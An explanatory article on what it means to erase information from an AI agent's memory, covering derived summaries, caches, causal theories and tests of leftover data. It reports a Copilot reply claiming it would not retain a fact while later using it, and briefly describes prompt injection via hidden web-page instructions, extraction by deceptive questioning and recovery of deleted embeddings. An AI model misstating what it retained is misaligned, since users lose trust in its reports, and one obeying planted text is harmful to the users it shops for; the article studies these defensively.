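# When an AI agent's memory counts as erased: retrieval, causal influence and the agent that never saw it

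## Where an AI agent keeps what it has been told

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do as well as what to write. The model reads a task, calls tools such as a web search, a calendar or a shop's checkout, reads the results and continues until the task is done. The first agents started each task with no record of earlier ones. Many now work for the same person for weeks or months and keep notes, which makes them more useful. It also raises the new question of what has to change before something an agent is told to forget is gone.

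Erasure is harder to define for an agent than for an address book, because a single remark ends up in several places and forms. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that it defines by persistence, meaning that what an agent does now depends on state it built up earlier, beyond the current prompt. That state can include permissions, task lists and passwords. People usually ask an agent to forget something they told it, which can be in the model's weights, in a memory store outside the model, or in the running state of a live session.

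### Weights, memory store and running state

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that it uses to predict what comes next in a text. Chatting does not change them. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, notes that a language model on its own keeps no state between calls; the software around it stores the messages and feeds them back in. A remark can therefore affect the weights only if the developer later trains a model on the conversation. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a setting for this on. By default, it does not do so for business accounts.

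Once a remark is in the weights, it is hard to remove because it isn't stored in any single number. Ding and colleagues note that weights have no tombstone, the marker a database leaves in place of a deleted row. They also describe a few research systems, including TMEM, that write into small add-on weights while the agent is working, so a remark can be in such an agent's weights from the first day.

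On each call, the model can use its weights and its context, the text that the software assembles for that call from instructions, recent messages, tool results and perhaps some older notes. Context has a size limit, long contexts are expensive, and models tend to make less use of material in the middle of them. So the software keeps older material in a memory store, a database outside the model, and fetches pieces of it when they look relevant.

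A stored entry usually counts as relevant to a query if the two have similar embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Agentic Memory* (2026) gives the usual operations on a store as add, update, delete and retrieve, where retrieve returns the *k* entries most similar to a query. A request for a cheap kettle can therefore retrieve an old note about shops that never mentions kettles. *Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) treats an embedding as a copy of the original text, because an attacker can reconstruct much of the text from the numbers.

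*Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists other places where a live session holds information, including the transcript, the summaries the agent writes to shorten a long transcript, pending plans, and the KV cache. As a model reads its context, it computes intermediate numbers called keys and values for every token (a word or piece of a word). The server stores them in the KV cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Beyond the model's first layer, a token's keys and values depend on the tokens before it, so if someone deletes a sentence from the middle of a transcript, the cached numbers for everything after it still reflect that sentence until the server recomputes them.

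### One message about shop A

On Monday a user tells a shopping assistant to avoid shop A. The software saves the message and its embedding in the memory store. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day, which includes the remark along with a dentist's appointment and a sister's nut allergy. On Sunday it builds a weekly profile of the user from the daily summaries, without rereading Monday's message. The next Tuesday the user asks for a kettle. The software fetches the profile, and the assistant plans to buy one from shop B and waits for approval. Then the user asks it to forget what they said on Monday.

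The *record* is the one stored item that somebody wants erased, in this case Monday's message. A *derived memory* is anything the assistant wrote or computed with the record in view, either directly or through something else it had written. By Tuesday the assistant has several derived memories.

| Where | What is there on Tuesday | Does deleting Monday's message change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory store: message | The user's words and their embedding | Yes, if the software removes both |
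| Memory store: daily summary | A line on shop A among unrelated facts | No |
| Memory store: weekly profile | "Avoids shop A", copied from the summary | No |
| Running state: plan | "Buy the kettle from shop B" | No |
| Running state: KV cache | Numbers computed with the profile in context | No |
| Weights | Nothing, unless the developer trains on the chat | No |

The plan is the awkward row. It came from the record, and yet a search for "shop A" will not find it.

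In *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), a test of what persists after deletion, the delete operation removes only the exact entry it points to. The summary survives because it is stored as a separate object. The structure of the store also doesn't show what a summary took from a message. Ameur and colleagues planted 35 secrets in test conversations, and a small model (1.5 billion parameters) copied the exact secret into a derived memory for 14 of them and its topic for 22. A list of which memories came after which messages would not have distinguished these cases.

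### Memories written from memories

The weekly profile is an ordinary product of these systems. In the common loop that Ameur and colleagues describe, the software uses embedding search to retrieve memories related to new messages, then gives the model both the messages and the memories. The model writes new memories, which may be extracted facts such as "Alice moved to Lyon", corrections of older facts, or summaries. The software embeds and indexes these, later searches bring them into new prompts, and the model writes further memories from them.

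Because of this loop, a short context does not guarantee that an agent forgets what it was told. Ohrimenko gives the example of a chatbot whose context holds only the last five messages. In message 1, a user mentions living in Paris. By the time the model writes message 8, message 1 has dropped out of its context, but message 4 is still there. The model wrote message 4 with message 1 in its context, so message 8 also reveals the user's location.

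The loop also means that much of a store is text the user never wrote. Ameur and colleagues say that most of it is, and report a run in which a model wrote 967 derived memories from 2,795 conversational turns. Their system stores the turns too, so the derived memories are only about a quarter of the entries. "Most" would be accurate for a store that keeps only extracts and summaries.

The memory lists in consumer products are of that sort, and users seldom ask for what goes into them. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by volunteers and found that only 4% followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied a larger set of donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that ChatGPT had made more than 95% of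 the entries unprompted. Both studies searched for trigger words such as "remember", so they would have missed indirect requests, though only a large number of these would change the result much. Unrequested entries can still be accurate, and Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries they examined to be directly grounded in what the user had said. But the model chooses the wording and can overstate what the user said. Zaman and Hoque found that it had turned passing mentions of symptoms into lasting diagnostic traits.

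Some products have since moved further from storing the user's own words. OpenAI's announcement *Dreaming* (June 2026) describes a background process that builds ChatGPT's memory from many conversations and keeps revising it. In the company's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. No message contains the second sentence, so a user who wanted to delete its source would have to work out which chats it came from.

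### How designers usually build deletion

Deletion has received much less attention than storage and search. Ding and colleagues coded each of their 435 works by the operations it covers. Retrieval appears in 269, writing in 200, forgetting in 66, and rollback, their term for undoing the effects of a bad record, in 27. *Selective Forgetting* (2026) also argues that earlier designs concentrate on writing and reading and offer little on principled removal.

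Ding and colleagues find that forgetting, where it does appear, mostly changes what the search returns. One common method is decay, in which the software lowers a memory's weight over time so that it surfaces less often, but the right query will still find it. Another is a delete button, which removes the item the user can see but leaves the summaries and embeddings made from it.

Memory tools differ in the kinds of deletion they support. *HEAMS* (2026), a framework for testing agent memory, lists the options in several of them. Mem0 deletes a record if the caller supplies its ID, and HippoRAG 2 deletes a passage if the caller supplies its exact text. In Letta, the agent can edit its core memory when a user asks it to forget something, but it cannot delete archived passages or the conversation history. A user who says "forget what I told you about shop A" has supplied neither an ID nor an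 exact text, so some other part of the system must first identify the entries the user means.

Even within one product, deleting a conversation can affect memory differently. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two designs. In the older one, Claude keeps a synthesis of the user's chats and refreshes it within 24 hours, and deleted conversations drop out of it. In the newer one, Claude saves separate topics as the user talks, and these remain after the user deletes the conversation they came from, so the user has to find and delete them individually. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to erase a saved memory to delete both the memory and the chat where they first mentioned it, and then to remove the information from the memory summary, other chats, files and connected apps.

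Ding and colleagues consider the objection that designers may have neglected deletion because it rarely matters, since most of what an agent stores is disposable and a wrong preference can be overwritten. They accept this for short-lived state but reject it for state that is both lasting and consequential, such as credentials or learned policies. The shop A remark falls somewhere between. Overwriting it would be enough if the user had only changed their mind, but not if the user wanted nobody to know they had ever said it.

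### The record and the fact it states

Suppose that on Wednesday the same user had asked the assistant to draft a complaint to shop A about a missing refund. Deleting Monday's message would remove that record, but anyone who read the complaint could still guess that the user avoids the shop. Forgetting one message does not erase information that other messages also carry, which Ameur and colleagues count among the limits that no storage scheme can remove.

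It is probably normal in long conversations for a fact to be recoverable from messages other than the one that disclosed it. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts and found that only 1.8% of the evidence for them elsewhere in the history was in the same session as the disclosing message. Most of the facts could still be recovered after that message and everything derived from it were deleted. This is a failure if the user wanted the fact itself erased, but not if the user only wanted the message gone.

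A user may also want to erase a message but keep the preference it expressed. For example, they may regret an angry message about shop A and still want the assistant to shop elsewhere. Some memory designs store the message and the preference separately. In *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents*, Nguyen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence nodes, which hold the original interactions, from fact nodes and from abstraction nodes such as a persona. They warn that a claim in a profile may stay active after the interaction that supported it is removed. This is correct if other evidence supports the claim, and a fault otherwise.

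Erasing a record is a better-defined job than erasing a fact. Someone can point to the record and, with good logs, list what the agent wrote while the record was in its context. To erase a fact, someone has to judge every other item that might imply it, including items the user wants to keep.

### Deleting and suppressing

ChatGPT's memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references to the information but does not delete the source. This is *suppression*, which stops an agent from stating information it still holds. Nguyen and colleagues similarly distinguish forgetting, which makes a memory less likely to surface, from deleting, which changes what remains stored or recoverable.

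Telling an agent to forget something is often suppression too. Ohrimenko removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot replied that it would not retain the information, but referred to it later in the same chat, which still contained the earlier messages. The request can also make matters worse, because "forget that I avoid shop A" is a new message that contains the fact. Yao and colleagues found that such instructions appear to work when tested with an ordinary task but fail when the tester probes for the information in several ways. In the kettle example, an assistant told not to mention shop A can also obey and still buy from shop B because of what the user said on Monday.

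Sometimes an assistant should suppress a memory instead of deleting it. For example, OpenAI wants ChatGPT to follow the instruction "don't bring up Stan again", but an assistant that had deleted every trace of Stan would have no record of which name to avoid.

### Who wants something erased

Ohrimenko lists reasons a user might want something erased: it was confidential and they regret sharing it, it is out of date, they do not want it to shape later answers, or they worry that the assistant will pass it to an outside party through one of its tools. These reasons call for different kinds of erasure. A user with a secret cares about who can recover it, including someone who steals a backup, while a user who has made peace with shop A cares about where the agent buys the next kettle and may not mind if an old message stays in an archive.

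An operator, the company or engineer who runs the agent, may have a reason for erasure that the user doesn't know about. Suppose the words "avoid shop A" came from a web page where a rival seller had hidden instructions for AI agents, an attack called prompt injection. Yao and colleagues consider this the common case. The agent reads the page and works the text into its summaries and plans, and a detector flags it only afterwards. The operator then wants the planted text to stop affecting purchases but may well want to keep a copy as evidence, which a user trying to erase a secret would not accept.

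Other people ask about the agent itself. Someone who has worked with an assistant for a year may ask whether it is still the same assistant after the operator has erased part of its memory. An auditor may want to know whether its decisions can now be told apart from those of an assistant that never read the page. Checking that a search for "shop A" comes back empty does little to answer either question.

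People who ask whether a record is gone may want to know whether anyone can retrieve it, whether anything derived from it still affects what the agent does, or whether the agent is indistinguishable from one that never saw it. They also differ in what they are willing to lose. The operator might delete the whole week's memory to be safe. The user would probably like to keep the dentist's appointment and the note about the nut allergy, which are in the same summary as shop A.

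## Three standards for erasure and the cases that separate them

Suppose shops A and B sell nearly the same kettle at the same price. An assistant that never received Monday's message buys from shop B 50% of the time. A second assistant received the message, and its operator later deleted it but left the daily summary. This second assistant buys from shop B 90% of the time.

These figures are made up. In a real test, the tester has to measure the first figure, because an agent may favour one of two similar shops without any instruction. When Yao and colleagues gave agents a choice of this kind, those that had never seen the preference avoided the excluded provider 32% of the time.

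### What each standard requires

Under the *accessibility standard*, a record is erased when a named seeker with stated means can no longer retrieve it. The seeker might be a relative who can only chat with the agent, or an engineer who can read the disk. According to Ameur and colleagues, databases leave deleted rows in the unused pages of their files, and index files keep embeddings that the software has only marked as deleted. They also read Mem0's code and found that version 2.2.1 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table. Only the engineer could find this leftover data. Some systems keep old entries on purpose. Nguyen and colleagues describe Kumiho, which omits outdated memories from normal searches but returns them on explicit request, so that auditors can follow how a memory changed.

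Applying this standard also requires specifying what the seeker wants to learn. A seeker may be unable to recover the user's exact words but still be able to find out which shop the user avoids.

The *causal standard* counts a record as erased when nothing that came from it still affects the agent's outputs, whether or not a seeker could recover the record. If the only remaining trace of Monday's message is a pending plan to buy the kettle from shop B, nobody can recover the message from the plan, but it isn't erased by this standard because it still affects where the agent buys the kettle.

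Here the tester has to decide which outputs count. If the exact wording of every reply counts, almost any leftover fails the test, since one extra line in a summary can change a word in a reply. The same problem arises in a late theory of causation by David Lewis, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). In that theory, whatever changes the time or manner of an event can count as its cause, so a poisoned man's dinner would be a cause of his death because the full stomach slowed the poison. A tester can avoid this problem by naming the outputs that matter, such as purchases.

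The *counterfactual standard* counts a record as erased when the agent is indistinguishable from a *reference agent*, the agent that would exist had it never seen the record. A tester can compare either the two agents' behavior alone or everything they store. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020), in *Descent-to-Delete*, drew this distinction for models that must forget some training data. They call a method perfect if the whole saved state matches what retraining without the data would have produced, within a statistical margin set by ε and δ. Under their weaker requirement, only the published model has to match, and the developer may keep a "secret state" that does not.

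The tester also needs a rule for what else stays the same in the imagined history. Suppose the user's flatmate read Monday's message and sent the assistant a note repeating it. Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Control, Confidentiality, and the Right to be Forgotten*, leave other people's messages unchanged, even if they copy the deleted data, so the reference agent has the note and buys from shop B 90% of the time. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, imagine a world in which the user sent neither the data nor the deletion request. The flatmate would then have had nothing to copy, and the rate would be 50%. (Their formal definition avoids this case by assuming that the user tells nobody else.) An agent that buys from shop B 90% of the time could therefore match the reference agent under the first rule but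 differ from it by 40 percentage points under the second.

### Six cases

The table applies the standards to six situations that could follow the request to forget Monday's message. In all six, the seeker can question the agent and search its live memory store but cannot open backups.

| Case | Buys from shop B: this agent, reference agent | Accessibility | Causal | Counterfactual, purchases only | Counterfactual, whole state |
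|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Message deleted, summary kept | 90%, 50% | Not erased: the summary repeats it | Not erased | Not erased: 40-point gap | Not erased |
| 2. Only a sealed backup remains, which the agent never reads | 50%, 50% | Erased, except for someone who can open the backup | Erased | Erased | Not erased, if the backup counts as state |
| 3. Message and all derived memories deleted, nothing rebuilt | 50%, 50% | Erased | Not erased: the agent has lost the nut allergy | Erased for kettles, not for food | Not erased |
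| 4. Summary kept, and another source states the same fact | 90%, 90% | Not erased | Disputed: a cause that makes no difference | Erased | Not erased |
| 5. Everything kept, agent told not to mention it | 90%, 50% | Not erased | Not erased | Not erased: 40-point gap | Not erased |
| 6. Summary kept, counter-instruction added | 50%, 50% | Not erased | Not erased: two effects cancel | Erased for this choice only | Not erased |

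In cases 2, 3 and 6, the agent buys from shop B exactly as often as the reference agent. A tester who checked only kettle purchases could not tell a clean deletion from one that also erased the memory of the nut allergy, or from an agent that still has the summary.

Case 2 depends on whether the operator counts the backup as part of the agent's state. If so, the record is still there. If not, the record is gone for everyone except those who can open the backup. The causal verdict also holds only until someone restores the backup after a crash.

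Case 5 is suppression, where the seeker's means matter a great deal. A seeker who asks one direct question may learn nothing, but Yao and colleagues found that asking agents what they had been told to forget recovered the information in at least 87% of trials.

### Case 4: a cause that makes no difference

In case 4, the flatmate hasn't seen Monday's message but has had their own trouble with shop A and told the assistant to avoid it. The reference agent has this instruction too, so it buys from shop B 90% of the time. The summary of Monday's message is still in the memory store, but removing it would not change the rate. It is hard to say whether the message still affects the purchase, and philosophers have argued about cases like this for fifty years.

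In Lewis's original 1973 theory, one event depends on an earlier event if it would not have happened without the earlier one. The test is to keep the past unchanged until just before the earlier event, remove that event, and work out what would have followed. Lewis later extended the idea to chance, so that an event depends on an earlier one if its chance would otherwise have been much lower. In case 1, an order from shop B depends on Monday's message in this sense because its chance was 90% and would have been 50% without the message, even though the agent might have ordered there anyway. The definition doesn't specify how much lower the chance must be, so a gap of two percentage points would be open to argument. In case 4, the chance is 90% with or without the message, so the order does not depend on it.

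Lewis thought that an event could cause an outcome without making a difference to it. In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first one shoot. The first assassin caused the death, but if he had not fired, the second would have killed the dictator. This is *pre-emption*, in which one cause produces an effect and stops a second from producing it. Lewis therefore required only a chain of events in which each depends on the one before. The bullet in mid-air depends on the first assassin's shot, and the death depends on the bullet, because by then the second assassin has already decided not to fire.

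Memory search can produce the same structure. Suppose the software fetches only the best match for a query, which is the summary. The flatmate's note ranked second and would have been fetched if the summary hadn't existed. Once the search has passed over the note, the agent's lean towards shop B depends on the summary in its prompt, and the summary depends on Monday's message. The message is therefore a cause of the purchase, although the agent would have been just as likely to buy from shop B without it.

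If the software fetches both the summary and the note, and either would be enough to bring the rate to 90%, this is a case of *overdetermination*. There is no chain of dependence, because the agent's lean doesn't depend on either text by itself. Lewis thought that people have no clear judgement about such cases and that they were no good for testing theories.

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, give a definition that does return a verdict. They describe a situation with variables and with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Let S be 1 if the summary is in the prompt, F be 1 if the flatmate's note is, and L be 1 if the agent leans towards shop B. When the software fetches both texts, the equation is

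L = max(S, F).

For S = 1 to be an *actual cause* of L = 1, both must actually hold. Some setting of the other variables must also make L depend on S, and that setting must leave L at 1 as long as S stays at 1. The cause must also contain no unnecessary parts. Setting F to 0 meets these conditions, because L is then 1 with the summary and 0 without it. So the summary is an actual cause, and by the same argument so is the note. Halpern and Pearl likewise conclude that if two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, each match is an actual cause of the fire, even though one would have been enough to burn the forest down.

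Halpern later changed the definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) uses the modified version, which lets a tester hold other variables fixed only at the values they actually had. With F held at 1, removing the summary changes nothing, so the summary is now a cause only together with the note. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) defines both kinds of case without assuming any one theory and argues that the two main theories in this tradition violate a principle that any good theory should respect. An operator's promise that a record has no causal influence therefore means something different under each definition.

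When both agents are at 90%, a remaining cause still matters if the memory store may change again. Suppose the flatmate makes up with shop A and asks the assistant to delete the note. The reference agent drops to 50%, but the real agent still has the summary and stays at 90%. Monday's message now makes a difference of 40 points, months after the operator reported it erased. Checking for a difference is enough for someone who cares only about today's kettle, but anyone responsible for the memory store over a longer period should also look for remaining causes.

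The operator could instead have deleted Monday's message and everything derived from it, leaving only the flatmate's note. The agent would still buy from shop B 90% of the time because the fact would remain in the note, but the record would be erased under all three standards.

### Case 6: two effects that cancel

In case 6, the operator leaves the summary in place and adds an instruction favouring shop A, tuned so that the agent again picks shop B 50% of the time. Monday's message now affects the choice in two ways. It raises shop B's rate by 40 points through the summary, and lowers it by 40 points through the instruction, which the operator wrote because of the message.

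An example by Ned Hall has the same structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking allowed the hiker to keep walking. On Lewis's account, which traces causation along chains, the boulder therefore caused the hiker to keep walking. Many people find this absurd, since the hiker would have kept walking if there had been no boulder. Some conclude that causation does not always pass along a chain. Lewis accepted the result and said that people resist it because boulders usually stop hikers.

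*Metaphysics of Causation*, an introductory book, distinguishes total causes from contributing causes. A total cause makes a difference when its effects along all routes are added up, while a contributing cause makes a difference along at least one route when the others are held fixed. In case 6, Monday's message is a contributing cause of the choice but not a total cause.

An experiment can show this. James Woodward and others explain causation through interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes these as "surgical" changes, which alter one thing so that any change in the effect comes through that thing alone. Suppose a tester removes only the line about shop A from the summary. If the counter-instruction still shifts the agent's choices by 40 points, the agent now buys from shop B only 10% of the time. The record was therefore influencing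 the agent all along, while the instruction masked its effect.

The same thing could happen by accident if a routine clean-up deletes the old summary, leaving the agent with a strong preference for shop A. The two effects also cancel only for the choice the operator tuned. They may not cancel when the agent compares shop A with shop C, or answers a question about where the user likes to shop.

### Case 3: the gap that deletion leaves

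In case 3 the operator deletes Monday's message, the summary, the profile and the plan. No trace of shop A is left, and the agent buys from shop B 50% of the time, as it should. But the summary also recorded the sister's nut allergy. If the agent plans from its summaries, it no longer takes the allergy into account when it orders food, even if the original message about it is still in the memory store. Ohrimenko calls this "excessive deletion".

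The allergy's absence from the agent's memory counts as an effect of Monday's message, although the message had nothing to do with nuts. If the user had never sent it, nobody would have deleted the summary, and the agent would still have a record of the allergy. Lewis came to accept that absences like this one can be causes and effects, because people naturally say that a gardener's failure to water the plants killed them.

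Whoever is to blame for the gap, the agent is more likely to order the sister something with nuts in it than if the message had never arrived. One might still object that the blame lies with the operator's crude deletion and not with the message. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on counterfactual theories discusses a similar complaint. If the Queen had watered the plants, they would have lived, yet few people would name her as a cause of their death. One response is that only departures from what is normal or expected count as causes. Lewis's response was that everything an event depends on is a cause, and that people mention only the causes relevant to their purpose. On his view, the message and the careless deletion are both causes of the gap. Someone deciding whom to blame should still look at the deletion.

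A narrower reading of the causal standard would count only items that the agent wrote with the record in view. Case 3 passes on this reading, which is also easier to check, because an operator can go through a list of derived memories, but a gap does not appear on any list. Halpern and Pearl point out that every verdict about actual causes is relative to a model, and that somebody has to choose its variables. A model with variables only for shops leaves out the allergy, so it will not show the gap. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on a model a strength, since it shifts the argument to which model describes the situation better. An operator who reports no remaining influence should therefore also report which outputs they modelled.

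Deleting the whole summary removed the influence of shop A, but it also changed the agent's behaviour by another route, so it was not a surgical change in Woodward's terms. *AfterDeleteBench* includes a more careful operation that withdraws each summary that drew on the deleted record and rebuilds it from any surviving records it also drew on. The rebuilt summary includes the dentist's appointment and the allergy but not shop A.

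Chourasia and Shah (2023) argue in *Forget Unlearning* that a gap should not count against erasure. They imagine a system that responds to every deletion request by returning the same untrained model. The model is useless, but they count this as valid deletion because it holds nothing about the deleted person. A definition that requires a match with retraining would reject it, which they consider a fault in the definition. They are right if the purpose of erasure is to keep a secret. But an assistant that has forgotten everything is a poor result for a user who wants to keep using it. Of the three standards, only the counterfactual one and the wider reading of the causal one reflect that loss.

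### Whether the counterfactual standard contains the other two

Yao and colleagues define forgetting by comparing the agent with a twin that never saw the target. They say this definition covers three requirements: the record is no longer accessible, its derived influence is gone, and everything unrelated is still there. If they are right, an operator who meets this counterfactual standard also meets the retrieval and causal influence standards.

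It is nearly right when the tester compares whole states. If the agent's state is identical to the reference agent's, a seeker who examines it can learn only what they would have learned from an agent that never held the record. Given the same inputs from then on, the two agents will also act in the same way, or with the same probabilities, so the record doesn't affect anything the agent does later. The agent's state also includes the nut allergy, since the reference agent's does.

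For this to work, the state has to include everything the seeker can reach, such as backups, history tables and logs of deletion requests. Garg and colleagues point out that if a server stores files next to each other and erases one, even the gap left behind may show how large the file was and perhaps whose it was.

The causal side also has an exception. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that training on different data can produce the same model weights. A model can therefore match one trained without a certain record even though the developer trained it on that record. They compare this to a Lego castle built with identical blocks borrowed from two friends. If one friend wants their block back, the builder can hand over the other friend's spare and leave the castle as it is.

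An agent's memory can end up in the same position. Suppose the software stores each fact once, without its source. Monday's message produced the line "avoids shop A", and when the flatmate later said the same thing, the software discarded it as a duplicate. The reference agent would have written an identical line when the flatmate said it. Once the operator deletes Monday's message, the two agents' states are the same, but the real agent's line still came from that message. So meeting the counterfactual standard guarantees that the record makes no difference, but the record can still be a cause.

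This exception rarely matters in practice, because two identical states will respond identically to any later change. In case 4, by contrast, a later change to the store could bring out the hidden influence. The exception does matter to an auditor who wants to know what the operator did, because the auditor can't determine that from the final state. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to check the procedure rather than the resulting model.

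When the tester compares only outputs, the containment fails. In case 2 the purchases match while the record is still in a backup, and in case 6 they match while the summary is still in the live store. Testing more kinds of output helps in some cases. A comparison between shops A and C may expose case 6, and deleting the flatmate's note would expose case 4. No output test will expose case 2, because the agent never reads the backup.

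Chourasia and Shah prove that a system can pass the usual output test on every model it releases after a deletion and still reveal the deleted record to someone who sees only the releases, given enough time. The test allows each release to differ slightly from what retraining would have produced. A system with a secret state can use this allowance to leak a little about the record each time, and an observer who collects enough releases can recover it. A shopping assistant produces outputs every day, so a tester who compares them one at a time could miss a leak that shows up over a year of purchases.

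## Checking that a record can no longer be retrieved

To apply the accessibility standard, a tester specifies who might look for the record and what they can do, lists the places where it might be, and then tries to retrieve it as they would.

NIST, the US standards agency, takes the same approach to disks and other storage media. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025) defines sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The July 2025 draft, which NIST replaced with a final version that September, describes three grades of sanitization. *Clear* protects against simple recovery through the interface available to ordinary users. *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable. *Destroy* gives the same protection as *Purge* and makes the device unusable.

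A tester can grade seekers of an agent's records in a similar way.

| Seeker | Means | What the seeker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own search | Ordinary queries, a fixed number of results | Live entries in the memory store |
| A user | Direct, indirect and deceptive questions | Whatever the software puts in the agent's context |
| The operator | An administrator's access | Also logs, archives, history tables and backups |
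| A thief | The disks, the current keys and recovery tools | Also deleted data that is still on the disks |

The thief gets the current keys because many systems encrypt a whole disk under one key, and anyone with that key can read all of it. The ranking isn't strict, since the operator may keep a backup in a building the thief never enters.

### The agent's own search

The easiest test is to run searches and read the results. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) applies this test to thirteen configurations of agent memory, using 385 cases designed to be difficult. In each case, the software stores some facts, deletes or corrects one, and runs a query. The software passes if the top ten results contain all the text that should remain and none of the text that should be gone.

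Three systems that used no language model passed between 63% and 68% of the cases. They often failed when the deletion request and the stored entry wrote the same name differently. LangGraph's memory store passed 5% of the cases where an identifier differed in spacing, capitals or punctuation, and 3% where a name was in another language or script. Other cases tested whether a system could delete alice@x without also deleting alice.smith@x, and Mem0 passed only 31% of those. (Yang's audit of another system found that some failures of this kind were scoring errors.)

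Having a language model interpret each deletion request raised LangGraph's score from 63% to 93% and cost about 17 cents for the whole test. Results also depended on which step used the model. A-MEM, which uses a model to write memories but not to delete them, passed every case with variant names but none with similar addresses.

A system can pass this test while the record is still on disk. Lethe, a system that Yang built and included in the comparison, can mark a memory as "submerged but logged". The agent's search no longer returns the memory, but the operator can still find it easily, because the row stays in the database and a permanent log lists every change to it. The scoring also looks only for exact text, so it would miss a paraphrase of the deleted fact.

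### A user who asks

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested what a seeker could retrieve by questioning an agent without being able to open its memory store. They took long chat histories from a public benchmark and planted three secrets in each, using sentences such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829". There are about 5.6 billion possible codes, so an agent that repeats the right one must have got it from memory. The seeker asked for the code directly, asked what the agent remembered about the user, or posed as a developer who needed a dump of the memory.

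Even before anyone had deleted anything, the results depended heavily on how the seeker asked for the code and how many entries the software fetched. When the store held the user's full messages, GPT-4o-mini revealed the code in response to 66% of direct requests and 49% of general ones, but it always refused requests from someone posing as a developer. A tester who tried only that approach would have wrongly concluded that the memory did not contain the code. Gemma 3 12B, a smaller open model, leaked the code in 47% of cases when the software fetched one entry per question and in about 90% when it fetched six.

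Chen and colleagues then compared five ways of handling a deletion request:

- leave everything in place, as a control;
- remove the code from the original messages only;
- remove it from the messages and rewrite the affected summaries from the cleaned text;
- remove it from messages and summaries alike, and drop any entry left empty;
- replace it everywhere with a redaction marker.

Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes the seeker can still recover after deletion. They calculate it separately for original messages and for summaries, and report the higher figure. When the memory consisted of key facts extracted from the chats, deleting only from the original messages left 21% of the codes recoverable on Gemma and 22% on GPT-4o-mini. The three methods that also dealt with the summaries reduced the score to zero on both models.

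On Gemma, the score was 21% even when nobody deleted anything, so a residue of about 20% doesn't show that deletion from the messages worked four times out of five. The model had already left most of the codes out when it wrote the summaries, and deleting the original messages made no measurable difference to those that remained.

The zeros are encouraging, but they come from only 50 chat histories per model, too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 6%. The task was also easier than most real requests, because the software knew the exact string to remove. A summary can express a dislike of shop A in many ways, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their exact matching would miss a paraphrase. They also left embeddings and caches for later work.

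### Deleted embeddings on the disk

The operator and the thief can look at the files directly. Many memory stores keep their embeddings in an HNSW index, a graph that links each embedding to others close to it. A search moves from neighbour to neighbour towards the query. Removing an embedding would break some of these links, so the software usually uses *soft deletion* instead, which marks the embedding as deleted and leaves it out of the results.

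In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) stored 5,000 Wikipedia entries in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 of them with the standard command. Ordinary requests for the deleted entries returned nothing, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file, practically unchanged. The type of index they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. They could not read the file format of a third system, Weaviate, but the database grew after the deletion, and from this they inferred that the deleted embeddings were still there.

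Vec2Text, the program used to turn an embedding back into text, starts with a guess, computes the guess's embedding and compares it with the stolen one. A trained model then uses the difference to revise the guess, and the program can repeat the process. One round took 31 milliseconds and achieved almost all the accuracy the method could reach. At that speed, a thief with a single graphics card could process a million records in under nine hours.

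The reconstructions tend to give the subject and some of the names, but seldom the exact wording. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 46% of the places and 26% of the personal names from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies of living people. They recovered half the surnames from 1,000 invented patient records, but no dates of birth or record numbers. They also chose 50 deleted entries whose names appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and recovered a correct name or other identifying detail from nine of them. Those details can only have come from the deleted embeddings.

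The attack was much weaker on other material. On a scale of textual overlap from 0 to 1, the Wikipedia reconstructions scored 0.207, while fluent text generated from embeddings dominated by random noise scored about 0.07. Real intensive-care notes scored below 0.01, and text embedded with an OpenAI model scored 0.02. Chakraborttii and colleagues say an attacker does not need to know which embedding model the victim used, but the OpenAI result counts against this. Their supporting test seems only to have used several other models to compare finished reconstructions with the originals.

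The low scores offer an operator little reassurance, because they measure how well the inversion program works, not what remains on the disk. After further training on medical text and a wider search for candidate sentences, the score on intensive-care notes rose to 0.232 for the records kept in that comparison. Someone who copies the index today could run a better program on it later.

### Destroying the key

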